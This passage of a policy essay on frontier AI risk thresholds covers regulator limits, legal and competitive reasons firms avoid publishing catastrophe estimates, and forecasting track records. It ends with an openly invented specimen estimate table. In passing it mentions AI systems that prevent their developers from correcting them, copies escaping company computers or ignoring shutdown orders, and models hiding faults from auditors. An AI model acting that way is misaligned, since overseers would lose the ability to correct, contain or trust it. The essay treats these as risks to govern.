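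A developer can also change those limits. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in that framework saying OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that no private company should make such decisions, because all of them profit from having the best model on the market. Some customers responded to the Astra delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI itself has called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

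In other industries, governments often set the limit on acceptable risk. British safety regulators, for example, treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on any member of the public. A plan with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would expose each person to as much risk of death as 100 years at that limit.

A limit of this kind should apply to the chance of harm, not the chance of success. Shelving an unsafe model can count as failure, so a regulator that demanded a 90 percent chance of success might encourage companies to release models they should hold back.

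### Why companies might refuse

A developer's lawyers would probably advise against publishing an estimate. If the developer stated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and went ahead, people who were harmed could quote the number in court. This fear seems reasonable. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had analysed a risk and its costs before accepting it. Staying silent gives less protection than it used to, now that executives have publicly stated their own p(doom)s. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and what companies send to the AI Office is kept confidential. Legislators could extend similar protection to honest risk estimates.

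Competition also discourages developers from publishing estimates. A company that published a 60 percent chance of success would look worse than rivals that published nothing, even if their estimates would have been 30 percent. A regulator could solve this by requiring every developer to file an estimate for the same event on the same day. It would also have to penalise inflated estimates, or companies would have the same motive for strategic misrepresentation as railway promoters.

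Some developers think forecasting is the wrong task. OpenAI describes safety as a science that learns "from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles", as the Future of Life Institute records. On this view, a company learns more from finding and fixing faults in real systems than from arguing over whether a plan has a 40 or a 60 percent chance of working. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists its methods as fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treats full safety cases as a goal.

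The argument is strongest where faults show up early and cause limited harm. It is weaker for a system that could prevent its developers from correcting it, because they would measure the failure too late to fix it. Measurement can also help with forecasting. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wanted quantitative models of how dangerous tendencies change as AI systems grow, so that it could anticipate sudden failures.

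A company that runs many tests on its models can easily forecast the results. Before testing each new model, its staff could write down the probability that the model will pass each test. That might produce a hundred scored forecasts a year, which would largely make up for the shortage of milestones. Even accurate forecasts, though, wouldn't show that the staff can predict how a superhuman system will behave.

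### A specimen estimate

The estimate below is for an imaginary company, and its figures are invented. The panel multiplies the chances of follow-through (80 percent), readiness (60 percent) and efficacy (65 percent) to get 31 percent. It then allows a 15 percent chance that its analysis is badly wrong, in which case it gives the plan a 10 percent chance of working. This lowers the estimate to about 28 percent (0.85 × 0.31 + 0.15 × 0.10). Delaying by a year would raise readiness from 60 to 80 percent.

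| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Plan | Version 4, published 1 December 2026 |
| Success | By 31 December 2030, the company has used an AI that outperforms its best researchers for 12 months. No copy has run outside its computers or kept running for an hour after an order to shut down. |
| Failure | Anything else, including shelving the system or missing the date |
| Conditions | The company starts training in July 2027. The forecast is void if a government halts development or another company's AI causes a catastrophe first. |
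| Success probability | 28% |
| If the company delays by a year, whatever its tests show | 37% |
| Chance that the company loses control of the system by the same date | 9% |
| Estimators | Seven people whom a regulator chose and paid a flat fee. Their own answers ranged from 8 to 51%. The company's team said 46%. |
| Evidence that the plan will work | Auditors found 31 of 40 planted faults in current models. |
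| Evidence that it won't | Nobody has tried the method on a model able to hide its faults from the auditors. |
| Next milestone | By 30 June 2027, auditors find at least 36 of 40 new planted faults (55% likely). The success probability rises to 41% if they do and falls to 12% if they don't. |
| Forecasting record | A Brier score of 0.21 for the company's last 48 forecasts, against 0.18 for outsiders on the same questions |
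| Decision | The regulator's limit for loss of control is 0.1%, so the company does not start training. The panel will publish a new estimate on 15 July 2027. |
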